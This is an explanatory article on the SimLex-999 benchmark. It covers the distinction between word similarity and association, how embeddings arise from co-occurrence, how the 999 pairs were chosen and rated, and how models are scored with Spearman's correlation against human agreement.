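# Comparing language model embeddings with human similarity ratings on SimLex-999

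## What are similarity, relatedness and association, and what does an embedding capture?

SimLex-999 is a list of 999 English word pairs that people have rated for similarity of meaning. Researchers use it to check whether a computer model represents words the way people understand them. How useful this check is depends on what "similarity" means. Car and bike are similar because both are wheeled vehicles that take people from one place to another. Car and petrol have little in common, since one is a machine and the other a liquid, but they are connected. Cars burn petrol, and the two appear together at petrol stations and in sentences. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) built *SimLex-999* around this contrast.

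Similarity is the likeness between the things that two words name. "Cup" and "mug" are very similar, and synonyms are the most similar because they name the same thing. Relatedness is broader and covers any connection in meaning, so "car" is related to "petrol" as well as to "bike". Association is the tendency of one word to bring another to people's minds. Psychologists measure it by giving volunteers a cue word and asking for the first related word that occurs to them. The strength of an association is the share of volunteers who give a particular answer. In the answers that Hill and colleagues examined, nearly half of the people given the cue "quart" wrote "milk".

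Words can be associated with hardly any connection in meaning. Wiggle brings giggle to mind because the words rhyme. *The Tug of War between Taxonomic and Thematic Relations in Young Toddlers* lists cottage and cheese, and couch and potato, which are associated only because English joins them in a phrase. The literature uses all these terms inconsistently. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, use relatedness and association interchangeably. Turney and Pantel (2010), in *From Frequency to Meaning*, call two words associated when they often occur together in text, which can be measured by counting words, without asking people for their associations.

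Similarity and association overlap, but they come apart in both directions, as these examples from Hill and colleagues and from Turney and Pantel show.

| | Strongly associated | Weakly associated, or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar** | car–bike, doctor–nurse | camel–dromedary, horse–platypus |
| **Not similar** | car–petrol, cradle–baby | calculus–candy |

The top right cell, for pairs that are similar but weakly associated, is the hardest to fill. Such pairs usually include a rare word. A dromedary is a camel, but few people who hear "camel" think "dromedary". Pairs that are associated but not similar, such as car and petrol, are common because different things often interact, in the world and in language. Most similar pairs are also associated, so a model that had learned only association would still rank many similar pairs near the top.

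### Same kind of thing, same scene

Psychologists make a closely related distinction between taxonomic and thematic links. Taxonomically linked things are of the same kind and share features, while thematically linked things "go together" in an event. *Features, labels, space, and time* (Davis and Yee, 2018) gives tea as the taxonomic partner for coffee and spoon as the thematic one. It also reviews evidence that the two kinds of link depend on different parts of the brain, the anterior temporal lobe for taxonomic links and the angular gyrus for thematic ones.

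The two kinds of partner are seldom the same. *Different influences on lexical priming for integrative, thematic, and taxonomic relations* explains that thematic partners play complementary roles in a scene, which objects with the same properties can rarely do for each other. For example, chalk is used with a blackboard, not with a marker, even though it is more similar to a marker.

People do not entirely separate taxonomic from thematic links, even when asked to. In *Neural underpinnings of thematic and taxonomic processing in indirect semantic priming*, Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked 21 volunteers to rate pairs of products from 1 to 7 on whether the two belonged to the same category or had the same features. Taxonomic pairs, such as airliner and helicopter, averaged 5.00, and unrelated pairs, such as airliner and shirt, averaged 1.93. Thematic pairs, such as airliner and suitcase,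 averaged 4.14, much closer to the taxonomic average than to the unrelated one. The materials were unusual (imaginary products that a famous brand might launch), so the exact gap deserves little weight. But thematic connections evidently have some influence on human judgements of likeness, and a model's judgements should be read with that in mind.

### Words as points in a space

An embedding is a list of numbers, also called a vector, by which a model represents a word or a longer text. The simplest way to make one is to count. Pick some context words, go through a large body of text, and record how often each context word turns up near the word of interest. With counts from Wikipedia and just two context words, pie and computer, Jurafsky and Martin's figures give these vectors:

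- cherry: (442, 2)
- digital: (5, 1670)
- information: (5, 3325)

Each word is now a point on a graph, with pie on the horizontal axis and computer on the vertical axis. The arrow from the origin to cherry lies close to the pie axis. The arrows to digital and information lie close to the computer axis and nearly overlap.

The usual measure of how close two such arrows are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors $a$ and $b$ with two numbers each,

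$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|} = \frac{a_1b_1 + a_2b_2}{\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2}\,\sqrt{b_1^2+b_2^2}}$$

The top line, the dot product, is large when both vectors have large values in the same places. For cherry and information it is 442 × 5 + 2 × 3325 = 8,860. The bottom line is the product of the two lengths, about 442 × 3325, or 1.47 million, so the cosine is about 0.006. For digital and information the top and bottom lines are almost equal, and the cosine rounds to 1. The same formula works for any number of dimensions, with more terms.

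Dividing by the lengths matters because common words have long vectors. For example, *information* occurs near *computer* about twice as often as *digital* does, and its raw dot product would be larger because of that frequency. Dividing by the lengths leaves only the angle between the vectors. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Counts are never negative, so vectors made of counts cannot have a cosine below 0. Most embeddings in use are not plain counts. They have roughly 50 to 1,000 numbers, some of them negative, and no single number has a clear interpretation.

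A cosine measures how close two words are within one particular space, but not why they are close. *What we mean when we say semantic*, a glossary by researchers from several disciplines, gives the example of knives and guns, which are far apart in a space of kitchen implements but close together in a space of potential weapons. Closeness therefore depends on what the space is built from, which for word embeddings is the contexts in which words occur.

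### The distributional hypothesis

In the 1950s, linguists including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed that words which occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an idea called the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". Someone who doesn't know the word reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, that it is superb over rice, and that its leaves go with salty sauces. Spinach, chard and collard greens appear in similar contexts, so the reader correctly concludes that ongchoi is a leafy green. English speakers sometimes call it water spinach.

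*Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness* (2012) explains the distributional hypothesis in both directions. Words that share many neighbours probably mean similar things, because people are making similar statements about them, and words that mean similar things will share neighbours, because people use them in similar ways. But "similar" is vague here, and the paper adds that the hypothesis is general enough to justify measures of relatedness just as well as measures of similarity. Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, criticises the hypothesis more sharply for specifying neither which facts about a word's distribution to collect nor which differences in meaning they will reveal.

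### Why coffee lands near cup

Word2vec, a widely used program for making embeddings, shows the mechanism in a bare form. Its skip-gram method gives each word two vectors, one for the word as a target (call it $w$) and one for the word as a neighbour of other targets (call it $c$). All of them start out random. Suppose that the program reaches the sentence "She poured hot coffee into her cup", with coffee as the target and a window of four words on each side. The neighbours are she, poured, hot, into, her and cup. The program also draws some noise words at random from the vocabulary, say matrix. Then it estimates, for each candidate, the probability $p$ that the candidate is a real neighbour of coffee:

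$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,\cdot\,w}}$$

A large dot product gives a probability $p$ near 1. To correct errors during training, the program adds a small multiple of each real neighbour's $c$ to coffee's $w$, in proportion to $1-p$, and subtracts a small multiple of each noise word's $c$, in proportion to $p$. It adjusts the $c$ vectors in the same way.

After many millions of such steps, the vector for coffee is roughly the sum of the vectors of the words that appeared near it, minus the vectors of random words. Two words with the same neighbours will have similar vectors.

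When cup is the target in the same sentence, its neighbours within four words are hot, coffee, into and her. Hot, into and her are also neighbours of coffee, because the two words' windows overlap. One sentence moves the vectors very little. But people often mention coffee and cups together, along with pouring, drinking, spilling and kitchens, and each mention pushes the two vectors in partly the same direction. So coffee should end up near cup, even though the process never compares a drink with a piece of crockery.

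Co-occurrence also affects dot products more directly, because many users add a word's two vectors together to get its final embedding. The dot product between the sums for coffee and cup then includes coffee's $w$ times cup's $c$, which training raises whenever cup appears beside coffee.

Latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older kind of embedding, behaves as this argument predicts. It builds its vectors from counts of how often each word occurs in each document, and *Different influences on lexical priming for integrative, thematic, and taxonomic relations* reports that LSA cosines rise with people's ratings of how strongly two things are thematically related.

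### Why tea lands there too, and why hot lands near cold

If the example sentence is changed to "She poured hot tea into her cup," "tea" has the same neighbours that "coffee" had, and training pushes its vector in the same way. This happens even if the two words never appear in the same sentence. Jurafsky and Martin call this second-order co-occurrence, meaning that two words have similar neighbours. First-order co-occurrence means that the words are neighbours themselves, as "wrote" and "book" often are. Embeddings capture real similarity through second-order co-occurrence, since words that can replace each other often name things of the same kind.

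Words that appear in the same contexts often have similar meanings, but not always. Hot and cold can both come before soup, weather and water, and good and bad can both come before news. A method that looks only at neighbouring words will place these opposites close together. Sahlgren grants that simple distributional models cannot tell synonyms from antonyms, but does not regard this as much of a defect. On Sahlgren's account, such a model describes the meanings found in text, and linguists bring categories such as "synonym" and "antonym" to it from outside. Turney and Pantel argue that opposites are in fact alike in most respects: hot and cold are both temperatures, and black and white are both colours. That is a fair description, but the closeness of opposites is still a problem for anyone who wants to use the vectors to produce a thesaurus, where swapping hot for cold would be a bad mistake.

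How strongly an embedding reflects each relation depends partly on the kind of co-occurrence it is built from. Sahlgren built two models from the same ten million words of high-school reading, and both placed *spoon* near *knife*. The first recorded which passages of about 150 words each word occurred in. It also placed *knife* near *cut* and *blade*, and near *Noni* and *Nimuk*, a boy and his dog in a story centered on a knife. The second recorded which words appeared within two words of each word, and placed *knife* near *hammer*, *shovel* and *pencil*.

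The width of the window can have a similar effect within word2vec. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment in which the nearest words to Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books, were the names of other fictional schools when the window was two words on each side. When the window was five words on each side, they were Dumbledore, Malfoy and half-blood. Embeddings trained with a narrow window mostly reflect the slot that a word fills in a sentence, while a wide window brings in the topic. Hill and colleagues tested whether narrowing the window made embeddings better at capturing similarity and found no evidence that it did.

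Co-occurrence favours relatedness because writers put words together for many reasons, and similarity between the things named is only one of them. Shared scenes, shared topics and stock phrases all affect the counts in the same way, and the cosine combines their effects into a single number.

The argument does not apply unchanged to large language models, which learn by predicting text and compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word based on its context. They can learn from what a sentence such as "a dromedary is a camel with one hump" states, whereas a method that only counts neighbouring words would treat it like any other sentence. Yet they too learn mainly from text, where coffee and cup often appear together. So when the vectors of any of these models rank word pairs in nearly the same order as people do, the model may have learned which things are alike, or only which words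 go together.

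## How was SimLex-999 built to keep similarity apart from association?

To find out whether a model has learned similarity or association, researchers need pairs of words that are associated but not similar, such as clothes and closet. People rated that pair 1.96 out of 10 in SimLex-999, but it scores 8.00 in WordSim-353, the most popular set before SimLex-999. Coast and shore, which are synonyms or nearly so, score 9.00 in SimLex-999 and 9.10 in WordSim-353. A model that had learned only association would probably rate both pairs near the top, which would match the human ratings in WordSim-353 but not the low SimLex-999 rating for clothes and closet.

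### What people rated before SimLex-999

The oldest of the well-known sets is RG-65, which Herbert Rubenstein and John Goodenough published in 1965. According to *A New Set of Norms for Semantic Relatedness Measures* (Szumlanski, Gomez and Sims, 2013), each volunteer received 65 slips of paper with two nouns on each, read them all, sorted them by "similarity of meaning", and then scored each pair from 0.0 to 4.0. The published scores are averages over 51 people according to the Association for Computational Linguistics' *RG-65 Test Collection (State of the art)*, but Hill and colleagues put the number at 15. When George Miller and Walter Charles repeated the study in 1991 with 30 of the pairs, their averages correlated with the originals at 0.97.

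WordSim-353 is larger, and it is less clear what its raters were judging. Gabrilovich (2002), in *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection*, reports that 13 people rated 153 of the pairs and 16 rated the other 200, all on a scale from 0 to 10. Raters were asked for a "similarity score", but the scale ran from "totally unrelated" to "VERY closely related", and they were told to count opposites as similar. Many evidently judged relatedness, since coffee and cup scored higher than car and train, and Maradona and football scored 8.62.

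Two other sets, MEN and MTurk-771, openly measure relatedness. MEN has 3,000 pairs. Raters saw two pairs at a time and chose the more related one, and a pair's score is the number of times it won in 50 such comparisons. The examples in the instructions included both car–automobile and wheels–car. MTurk-771 comes from *Large-Scale Learning of Word Relatedness with Constraints*, by Halawi, Dror and colleagues. Measuring relatedness is legitimate, but researchers often cited WordSim-353 and MEN as tests of similarity.

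### Two faults that are easy to confuse

Hill and colleagues found two faults in WordSim-353 and MEN. Many dissimilar pairs have high scores, and no pair that is associated but dissimilar has a low score. A dataset could avoid the first fault and still have the second.

RG-65's raters judged similarity, so associated but dissimilar words such as car and journey do not score high. But its low-scoring pairs are mostly unrelated words, such as noon and string, or rooster and voyage. A model that measured only association would therefore correctly rank those pairs at the bottom and gem and jewel at the top.

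Szumlanski and colleagues showed how little we can learn from such pairs. They asked people to rate how closely related in meaning the words were in each of the 30 pairs that Miller and Charles had used, on the same scale from 0 to 4.

| Pair | Similarity (Miller and Charles) | Relatedness (Szumlanski and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| coast–shore | 3.70 | 3.97 |
| furnace–stove | 3.11 | 3.67 |
| car–journey | 1.16 | 3.00 |
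| food–rooster | 0.89 | 2.59 |
| forest–graveyard | 0.84 | 2.01 |
| noon–string | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The average ratings for the pairs in the middle of the table changed a lot. Yet over all 30 pairs the two sets of averages still correlated at 0.91, not far below the 0.95 to 0.97 that other researchers got when they repeated the similarity ratings. So a model that reproduced people's *relatedness* ratings perfectly would score 0.91 on this test of *similarity*, because too few pairs have very different ratings to lower the score much.

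Agirre, Alfonseca and colleagues (2009), in *A Study on Similarity and Relatedness Using Distributional and WordNet-based Approaches*, tried to fix WordSim-353 by splitting it. Ideally, they wrote, one version would have ratings of similarity and another ratings of relatedness, but nobody had collected those, so they reused the old scores. Two people sorted the pairs by the relation between the words. Synonyms, opposites, identical words, and categories with their members counted as similar. Parts and wholes counted as related, as did pairs that fitted none of the listed relations but had an average score above 5. The remaining pairs counted as unrelated. WS-Sim contains the similar and unrelated pairs, and WS-Rel contains the related and unrelated pairs. The two subsets share 103 unrelated pairs, according to R Documentation's *WordSim353*.

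The split is useful, but it does not produce a test of similarity. In WS-Sim, every high-scoring pair is associated and every low-scoring pair is not, so a model of pure association would do well on it. Also requiring a model to do badly on WS-Rel would rule out a model of pure association, but it would not test whether the model gives low scores to pairs like clothes and closet, because no set had low human scores for such pairs. The ratings in WS-Sim also still come from people who answered WordSim-353's muddled question.

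WS-Rel is not a clean measure of relatedness either. Szumlanski and colleagues noticed that every WordSim-353 pair with a score of 9 or more is in the similar group. Some raters may have given closely related pairs lower scores because the words were dissimilar. If so, WordSim-353's scores mix judgements of similarity and relatedness, and dividing the pairs into groups cannot separate the two.

### Where the 999 pairs came from

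Hill and colleagues needed new pairs and new ratings. They started with associated words rather than similar ones, taking them from the largest collection of free associations in the United States. Nelson, McEvoy and Schreiber began that collection in 1973 because they needed good cue words for memory experiments, as they recount in *The University of South Florida Word Association, Rhyme and Word Fragment Norms*. More than 6,000 people took part, each responding to 100 to 120 cue words. Given "book", 43% wrote "read" and 5.5% wrote "study".

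Of 143 people who saw "ability", 17 wrote "capability", which gives an association strength of 0.119. The reverse link is stronger, since 35 of the 124 people who saw "capability" wrote "ability", a strength of 0.282. The two directions often differ, and across the whole collection they correlate at only 0.29. The single association figure that SimLex-999 gives for a pair therefore depends on which word was the cue.

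The collection covers 5,019 cue words, with an average of 149 people for each, and lists every answer that at least two people gave. That makes about 72,000 pairs, all associated to some degree.

Starting from associated pairs makes sense only if those pairs vary a good deal in similarity. Hill and colleagues checked this using WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of categories. They used closeness in the hierarchy as a rough measure of similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure correlated with association strength at 0.65, but more than 10% of the associated pairs scored below 0.25, including refrigerator–food and lung–disease. Others were near-synonyms, at the high end of similarity, such as deodorant and antiperspirant. The associated pairs also included many from the same category, such as cat and dog, and many opposites, such as good and evil.

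From these 72,000 pairs they removed any that contained a multiword phrase (hot dog and mustard) or a capital letter (Mexico and sun). Critics had objected to proper names in WordSim-353, where the rating for a pair such as Arafat and terror depends on the rater's politics. They then sampled 900 pairs, following rules about grammar and concreteness.

The other 99 pairs are unassociated. To make them, Hill and colleagues randomly re-paired the words from the 900 pairs and threw out any new pairs that appeared in the Florida collection. They also required both words to have been cues in the Florida study, since a pair might otherwise be missing from the collection only because nobody had tested it. One of the resulting pairs is dirty and narrow. Some of the 99 pairs may still be weakly associated, because each person in the Florida study gave just one answer per cue, and Nelson and colleagues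 warn that this makes their figures a poor guide to weak associations.

### Nouns, verbs, adjectives and concreteness

SimLex-999 has 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs.

| | Associated | Unassociated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun pairs | 600 | 66 | 666 |
| Verb pairs | 200 | 22 | 222 |
| Adjective pairs | 100 | 11 | 111 |
| Total | 900 | 99 | 999 |

SimLex-999 has no pairs that mix parts of speech, such as white and rabbit, or run and marathon. Hill and colleagues thought people would find it hard, and perhaps odd, to say how similar a colour is to an animal. To avoid ambiguity, they also kept only words used as one part of speech at least 75% of the time in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts.

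They also controlled concreteness, the degree to which a word names something that people can perceive directly. MEN and RG-65 consist mostly of concrete words, but everyday vocabulary does not. By the Florida ratings, 72% of the nouns and verbs in the British National Corpus are more abstract than "war". Most of the words in the Florida collection have a concreteness rating from 1 to 7, and Hill and colleagues used these ratings to sort the candidate pairs into four classes:

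- The first word is concrete (above 4), and the second is about as concrete.
- The first word is concrete, and the second is much less so.
- The first word is abstract (4 or below), and the second is about as abstract.
- The first word is abstract, and the second is much more concrete.

"Much" here means that the difference between the two words was larger than the median difference. Each of the four classes contributes 150 noun pairs, 50 verb pairs and 25 adjective pairs to the 900 associated pairs. This balance is meant to let researchers score a model separately on, say, abstract words or verbs, with enough pairs of each kind for a meaningful result.

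### How the raters learned what to rate

Hill and colleagues used examples rather than a definition to explain similarity to their raters. They doubted that one definition could cover nouns, verbs and adjectives, and expected that a definition with separate cases for each would make the job harder. They built the explanation around synonyms, an idea most people know from school.

The instructions to raters, which Hill and colleagues reproduce in full, begin with three pairs of synonyms (cup and mug, glasses and spectacles, envy and jealousy). They then give three pairs that are nearly synonyms (alligator and crocodile, love and affection, frog and toad) and three that are related but not very similar (car and tyre, car and motorway, car and crash). Raters who are unsure are asked to think back to glasses and spectacles and consider how close the new pair comes to being synonymous. The last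 paragraph assures raters that there is no right answer and that they can rely on "intuition or gut feeling".

The WordSim-353 instructions asked people to treat opposites as similar. The SimLex-999 instructions do not mention opposites, but a rater who asks whether smart and dumb are close to being synonyms will naturally answer no. Kliegr and Zamazal (2018) take the opposite view in *Antonyms are similar*. The SimLex-999 instructions also give no guidance on pairs from the same category, such as knife and fork, and Hill and colleagues acknowledge that people could reasonably rate such pairs as similar or not. Both are cutlery, but thinking of them as cutlery may also draw attention to how they differ.

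Before starting, each rater had to answer two checkpoint questions, one with concrete words and one with abstract words. Each question offered three pairs of associated words, and the rater had to pick the most similar pair. In one example, the options were bread–butter, bread–toast and stale–bread. Someone thinking of association could easily have chosen bread–butter. Raters answered more checkpoint questions just before the first adjectives and the first verbs.

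Raters scored each pair on a web page, using a slider that ran from 0 to 6 in whole numbers. The slider started at 0, but to give a 0 raters had to move it and bring it back, so that a skipped question could not be recorded as a 0. Pairs appeared in groups of about seven, because people tend to compare each item on a screen with all the others, and this becomes tiring with larger groups. The last pair of each group appeared again as the first pair of the next. Raters had to give it the same score as before, which reminded them how they had been using the scale.

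The raters saw the words without a sentence around them. Hill and colleagues considered asking for ratings in context, since many words have more than one meaning, but decided against it, partly because choosing the meanings and sentences would have brought in their own judgement. They also argued that each word in a pair usually makes clear which sense of the other is intended.

### From slider positions to published scores

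Hill and colleagues recruited 500 residents of the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All of them had ticked a box to say that they were native speakers of English. Hill and colleagues divided the 999 pairs into ten parts and gave each part to about 50 people, who rated 119 pairs each. The raters took between 8 and 21 minutes, so the fastest spent about four seconds on a pair.

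Each person rated 119 pairs, 20 of which were the same for everyone. Hill and colleagues called these 20 the consistency set and used them to compare people who had otherwise rated different pairs. According to the paper, the other 99 were unique to each of the ten parts. But ten sets of 99 plus the shared 20 would make 1,010 pairs, 11 more than SimLex-999 contains, so each part must have had about 98 unique pairs.

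Some people rate more generously than others. Hill and colleagues compared each person's average rating on the consistency set with the average for all raters. The difference was more than one point out of six for 32 people, though never more than two. They moved all of these raters' scores up or down by one point, except where a score was already at the end of the scale.

They then removed raters, using three rules:

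- The person's ratings agreed much less than usual with other people's. The cut-off was one standard deviation below the average.
- The person was among the 10% whose removal did most to raise agreement among the rest.
- The person got a checkpoint question wrong.

Only six people failed a checkpoint question. The rules removed 99 of the 500 raters, leaving at least 36 for every pair. Two of the rules remove people for disagreeing with the majority, whatever the reason. Some of those removed were surely clicking at random, and removing careless raters is normal in online studies, but someone who had thought hard about knife and fork and consistently scored such pairs high could have been removed too. The rules also raise any later measure of agreement among the remaining raters. Hill and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.67 between pairs of raters.

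The last step was to average the ratings for each pair and multiply by 10/6, so the scores run from 0 to 10. The average slider position was therefore about 1.2 for clothes and closet, which scored 1.96, and 5.4 for coast and shore, which scored 9.0.

### Did people really rate similarity?

In the final scores, similarity and association differ for many pairs. The association scores in this table are also on a scale from 0 to 10, so the 6.80 for student and pupil means that 68% of people who saw "student" answered with "pupil".

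| Pair | Association | Association rank (of 999) | Similarity | Similarity rank (of 999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| student–pupil | 6.80 | 12 | 9.40 | 12 |
| leave–enter | 2.16 | 89 | 1.38 | 841 |
| smart–dumb | 2.10 | 92 | 0.60 | 947 |
| attention–awareness | 0.10 | 895 | 8.73 | 58 |
| dirty–narrow | 0.00 | 999 | 0.30 | 996 |

Hill and colleagues also looked up the pairs in WordNet, which records a specific relation for 382 of them. Synonyms had an average similarity of 7.70, a category and its immediate member 6.62, two members of one category 4.94, and a part and its whole 3.93. Opposites had the lowest average similarity, 1.72, but the highest average association, 2.99, compared with 1.57 for synonyms. Much of the contrast between similarity and association in SimLex-999 therefore comes from opposites, and how far readers accept that contrast depends partly on whether they agree that smart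 and dumb, rated 0.60, are so dissimilar.

Hill and colleagues tested the SimLex-999 instructions directly by having 100 new people use them to rate the old WordSim-353 pairs. The average score fell from 5.91 to 4.07. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.73 on the WS-Sim pairs but only 0.38 on the WS-Rel pairs.

This is what one would expect if the new raters were judging similarity. By design, WS-Rel contains related pairs and unrelated pairs but no similar ones. The original raters scored the related pairs much higher than the unrelated ones. People judging similarity should give both kinds low scores, so their scores should agree little with the original ones. In WS-Sim, the high-scoring pairs are similar as well as associated, so raters should give roughly the same scores whether they judge similarity or association.

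One sentence in the paper contradicts this by placing the larger fall in ratings in WS-Sim instead of WS-Rel. The sentence is in both the 2014 preprint and the published 2015 version, but it almost certainly swaps the two names by mistake. According to the next sentence, associated but dissimilar pairs, which are in WS-Rel, did much to lower the average.

The two groups of raters in this test differed in more than their instructions. The original raters were 13 to 16 people with at least a near-native command of English, working more than a decade earlier, while the new raters were paid workers using sliders on a website. These differences could explain some of the fall in scores, but they don't easily explain why agreement broke down on WS-Rel and stayed mostly intact on WS-Sim. The experiment by Szumlanski and colleagues also suggests that the instructions mattered. When the question changed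 from similarity to relatedness, the ratings for car–journey changed a great deal and those for synonyms hardly changed. A cleaner test would give both sets of instructions to the same kind of rater. The data for one now exist, since Kliegr and Zamazal had online workers rate the WordSim-353 pairs again under both the original guidelines and new ones.

The raters seem to have found the task manageable. Most left a comment at the end, and Hill and colleagues report that 78% described the survey as clear, easy or similar.

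### Why association stays in the set

Hill and colleagues designed SimLex-999 to measure similarity alone, but they chose mostly associated pairs for it, 900 of the 999.

SimLex-999 includes associated pairs partly because so few similar pairs are unassociated that a set without association would contain hardly any pairs with high scores. Nearly all random word pairs are as unrelated as "dirty" and "narrow", and 999 of them would give people and models almost no differences in similarity to rank.

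More importantly, SimLex-999 needs associated pairs to test whether a model can separate similarity from association. Coffee and cup often occur together, which pulls their embeddings closer, but a model should still rate them as less similar than cup and mug. If the set had no associated pairs, a good score would not show that a model could make this distinction. The set therefore needs pairs with every strength of association, including both similar and dissimilar pairs among the strongly associated ones.

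The strength of association varies widely. It is 68% for student and pupil but 1% for attention and awareness, or one or two people out of about 150. Most of the pairs are towards the weak end, so "associated" often means only that a couple of Florida students made the connection.

This choice makes SimLex-999 an unrepresentative sample of the word pairs that someone might want to compare, because two words taken at random from a dictionary are usually unrelated. Telling related words from unrelated ones is useful in a search engine, for example, but only 99 pairs in the set test this ability directly.

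SimLex-999 gives the association strength of every pair, so researchers can also pick out the hardest part of the set. Hill and colleagues took the 333 most strongly associated pairs, a third of the total. Similarity scores in this group run from 0.23 for "shrink" and "grow" to 9.80 for "vanish" and "disappear", almost the full scale, so strong association is little help in predicting how similar people find two words. Every model that Hill and colleagues tried did worse on this group than on the full set.

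## How is a model scored against the ratings, and how high can a score go?

To score a model on SimLex-999, a researcher computes the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for the two words in each pair, then ranks the 999 pairs by that similarity. The human ratings give a second ranking of the same pairs, and the score is Spearman's ρ, the correlation between the two rankings. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016) explain in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* that such tests are popular because they are fast and take little computation, which lets researchers try many versions of a model quickly.

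### From cosines to ranks

Give the pair with the highest human rating rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on, then do the same with the cosines. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$, and $n$ is the number of pairs, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If the two orders match, every difference is 0 and ρ is 1. If one order is the reverse of the other, the fraction is 2 and ρ is −1. If one order is random, the fraction is about 1 and ρ is close to 0.

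The ratings run from 0 to 10 and cosines from −1 to 1. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation can handle the different scales, but it assumes a linear relationship, and a cosine of 0.8 may not mean twice as much similarity as 0.4. Spearman's ρ avoids this assumption by comparing ranks. A model whose cosines all lie between 0.60 and 0.80 can still score 1 if it puts the pairs in the same order as the ratings. However, ρ ignores the size of the gaps, so a model that places "student" and "pupil" far closer together than "dirty" and "narrow" gets no more credit than one that places them slightly closer.

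When several pairs have the same value, each gets the average of the ranks they would have filled, so two pairs tied for third and fourth place both get 3.5. Ties make the formula above slightly off, so statistical software computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, which gives the same answer as the formula when there are no ties. Cosines rarely tie, but an individual person's ratings often do, because each SimLex-999 rater spread 119 pairs over seven slider positions, an average of 17 pairs per position.

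Here is the calculation for six real pairs with their real ratings. The cosines are invented.

| Pair | Human rating | Rank | Invented cosine | Rank | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| student–pupil | 9.40 | 1 | 0.65 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| attention–awareness | 8.73 | 2 | 0.50 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| win–dominate | 5.68 | 3 | 0.45 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| leave–enter | 1.38 | 4 | 0.60 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| smart–dumb | 0.60 | 5 | 0.70 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
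| dirty–narrow | 0.30 | 6 | 0.10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 26)/(6 × 35) = 0.26. The score is low mostly because the imaginary model ranks smart–dumb first. Without that pair, ρ rises to 0.70. Without leave–enter, the other pair of opposites, it rises to 1, because the model puts the remaining four pairs in the same order as the human ratings.

With only six pairs, one mistake changes the score a lot. In the full set of 999, moving one pair from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the score by about 0.006. A model's score therefore drops a lot only when it makes the same kind of mistake on many pairs, as embeddings tend to do with opposites.

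Ranks also magnify small differences where many pairs have nearly the same rating. Smart–dumb and dirty–narrow are only 0.30 points apart, but 49 places apart in the full list. Gerz, Vulić and colleagues (2016) chose not to report ρ for opposites alone in *SimVerb-3500*, a set of 3,500 verb pairs rated with the SimLex-999 guidelines. They reasoned that every pair of opposites should get a very low rating, so the order among them is arbitrary and reproducing it is not meaningful.

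### How well people do

Researchers usually judge a score such as 0.5 by comparing it with human agreement. On SimLex-999, the average correlation is 0.67 between two raters and 0.78 between one rater and the mean of all the others. Gerz and colleagues list both figures.

The second comparison is closer to how a model is scored, because a model is also compared with the mean rating. *Word Similarity Datasets for Thai* (2019) makes this point about a Thai translation of SimLex-999, and *Introducing two Vietnamese Datasets for Evaluating Semantic Models of (Dis-)Similarity and Relatedness* (2018) calls the one-against-the-rest figure a more appropriate "upper bound" for automatic systems.

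A simple model of noise explains why the second figure is higher. Suppose that each rating is an opinion that all the raters share plus some private noise, such as a slip of the mouse or an odd reading of a word. When two raters correlate at $R$, both of them are noisy. When one rater is compared with the shared opinion itself, only one side is noisy, and the correlation should be $\sqrt{R}$. For SimLex-999 that is √0.67, or 0.82. The rule works fairly well on other datasets too:

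| Dataset | Two raters | One rater against the mean of the rest | Square root of the first figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| SimLex-999 in Thai | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| ViSim-400 (Vietnamese) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The observed figures all fall slightly below the square root, as expected, because the mean of the other raters still contains some noise and people also differ systematically.

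Raters agree more on some kinds of words than others. In SimLex-999, Hill and colleagues found that two raters' scores correlate at 0.79 on adjectives, 0.72 on verbs and 0.61 on nouns. Raters also agree more on abstract words (0.70) than on concrete ones (0.61), which surprised Hill and colleagues because people usually find concrete words easier to process. The researchers tentatively suggest that raters agree more on adjectives because many adjectives lie on a single scale, such as freezing, cold, warm and hot, while nouns and verbs are connected in more varied ways.

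The pattern for adjectives also appears in *Multi-SimLex* (2020), which collected similarity ratings in 12 languages. In every language, raters agreed more on adjectives than on nouns, verbs or adverbs. Overall agreement between two raters ranged from 0.53 in Russian to 0.73 in Yue Chinese, with English at 0.70.

Both human figures for SimLex-999 are inflated because they leave out the 99 raters whom Hill and colleagues removed. The 0.78 describes a typical rater who passed the filter, and a typical American who answered the advertisement would have scored lower.

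### Why neither figure is a ceiling

Hill and colleagues called 0.67 the "ceiling" for models, following what they described as common practice in the field. They justified the new dataset partly by noting that models had reached the ceiling on WordSim-353 but were still far below it on SimLex-999. Gerz and colleagues reasoned similarly about the 222 verb pairs in SimLex-999, on which two raters correlate at 0.717 and the best system at the time scored 0.727. That system, Paragram+CF, uses vectors trained on paraphrases and then adjusted with lists of synonyms and opposites. Gerz and colleagues treated the result as a fundamental limitation of the data and a reason to collect more.

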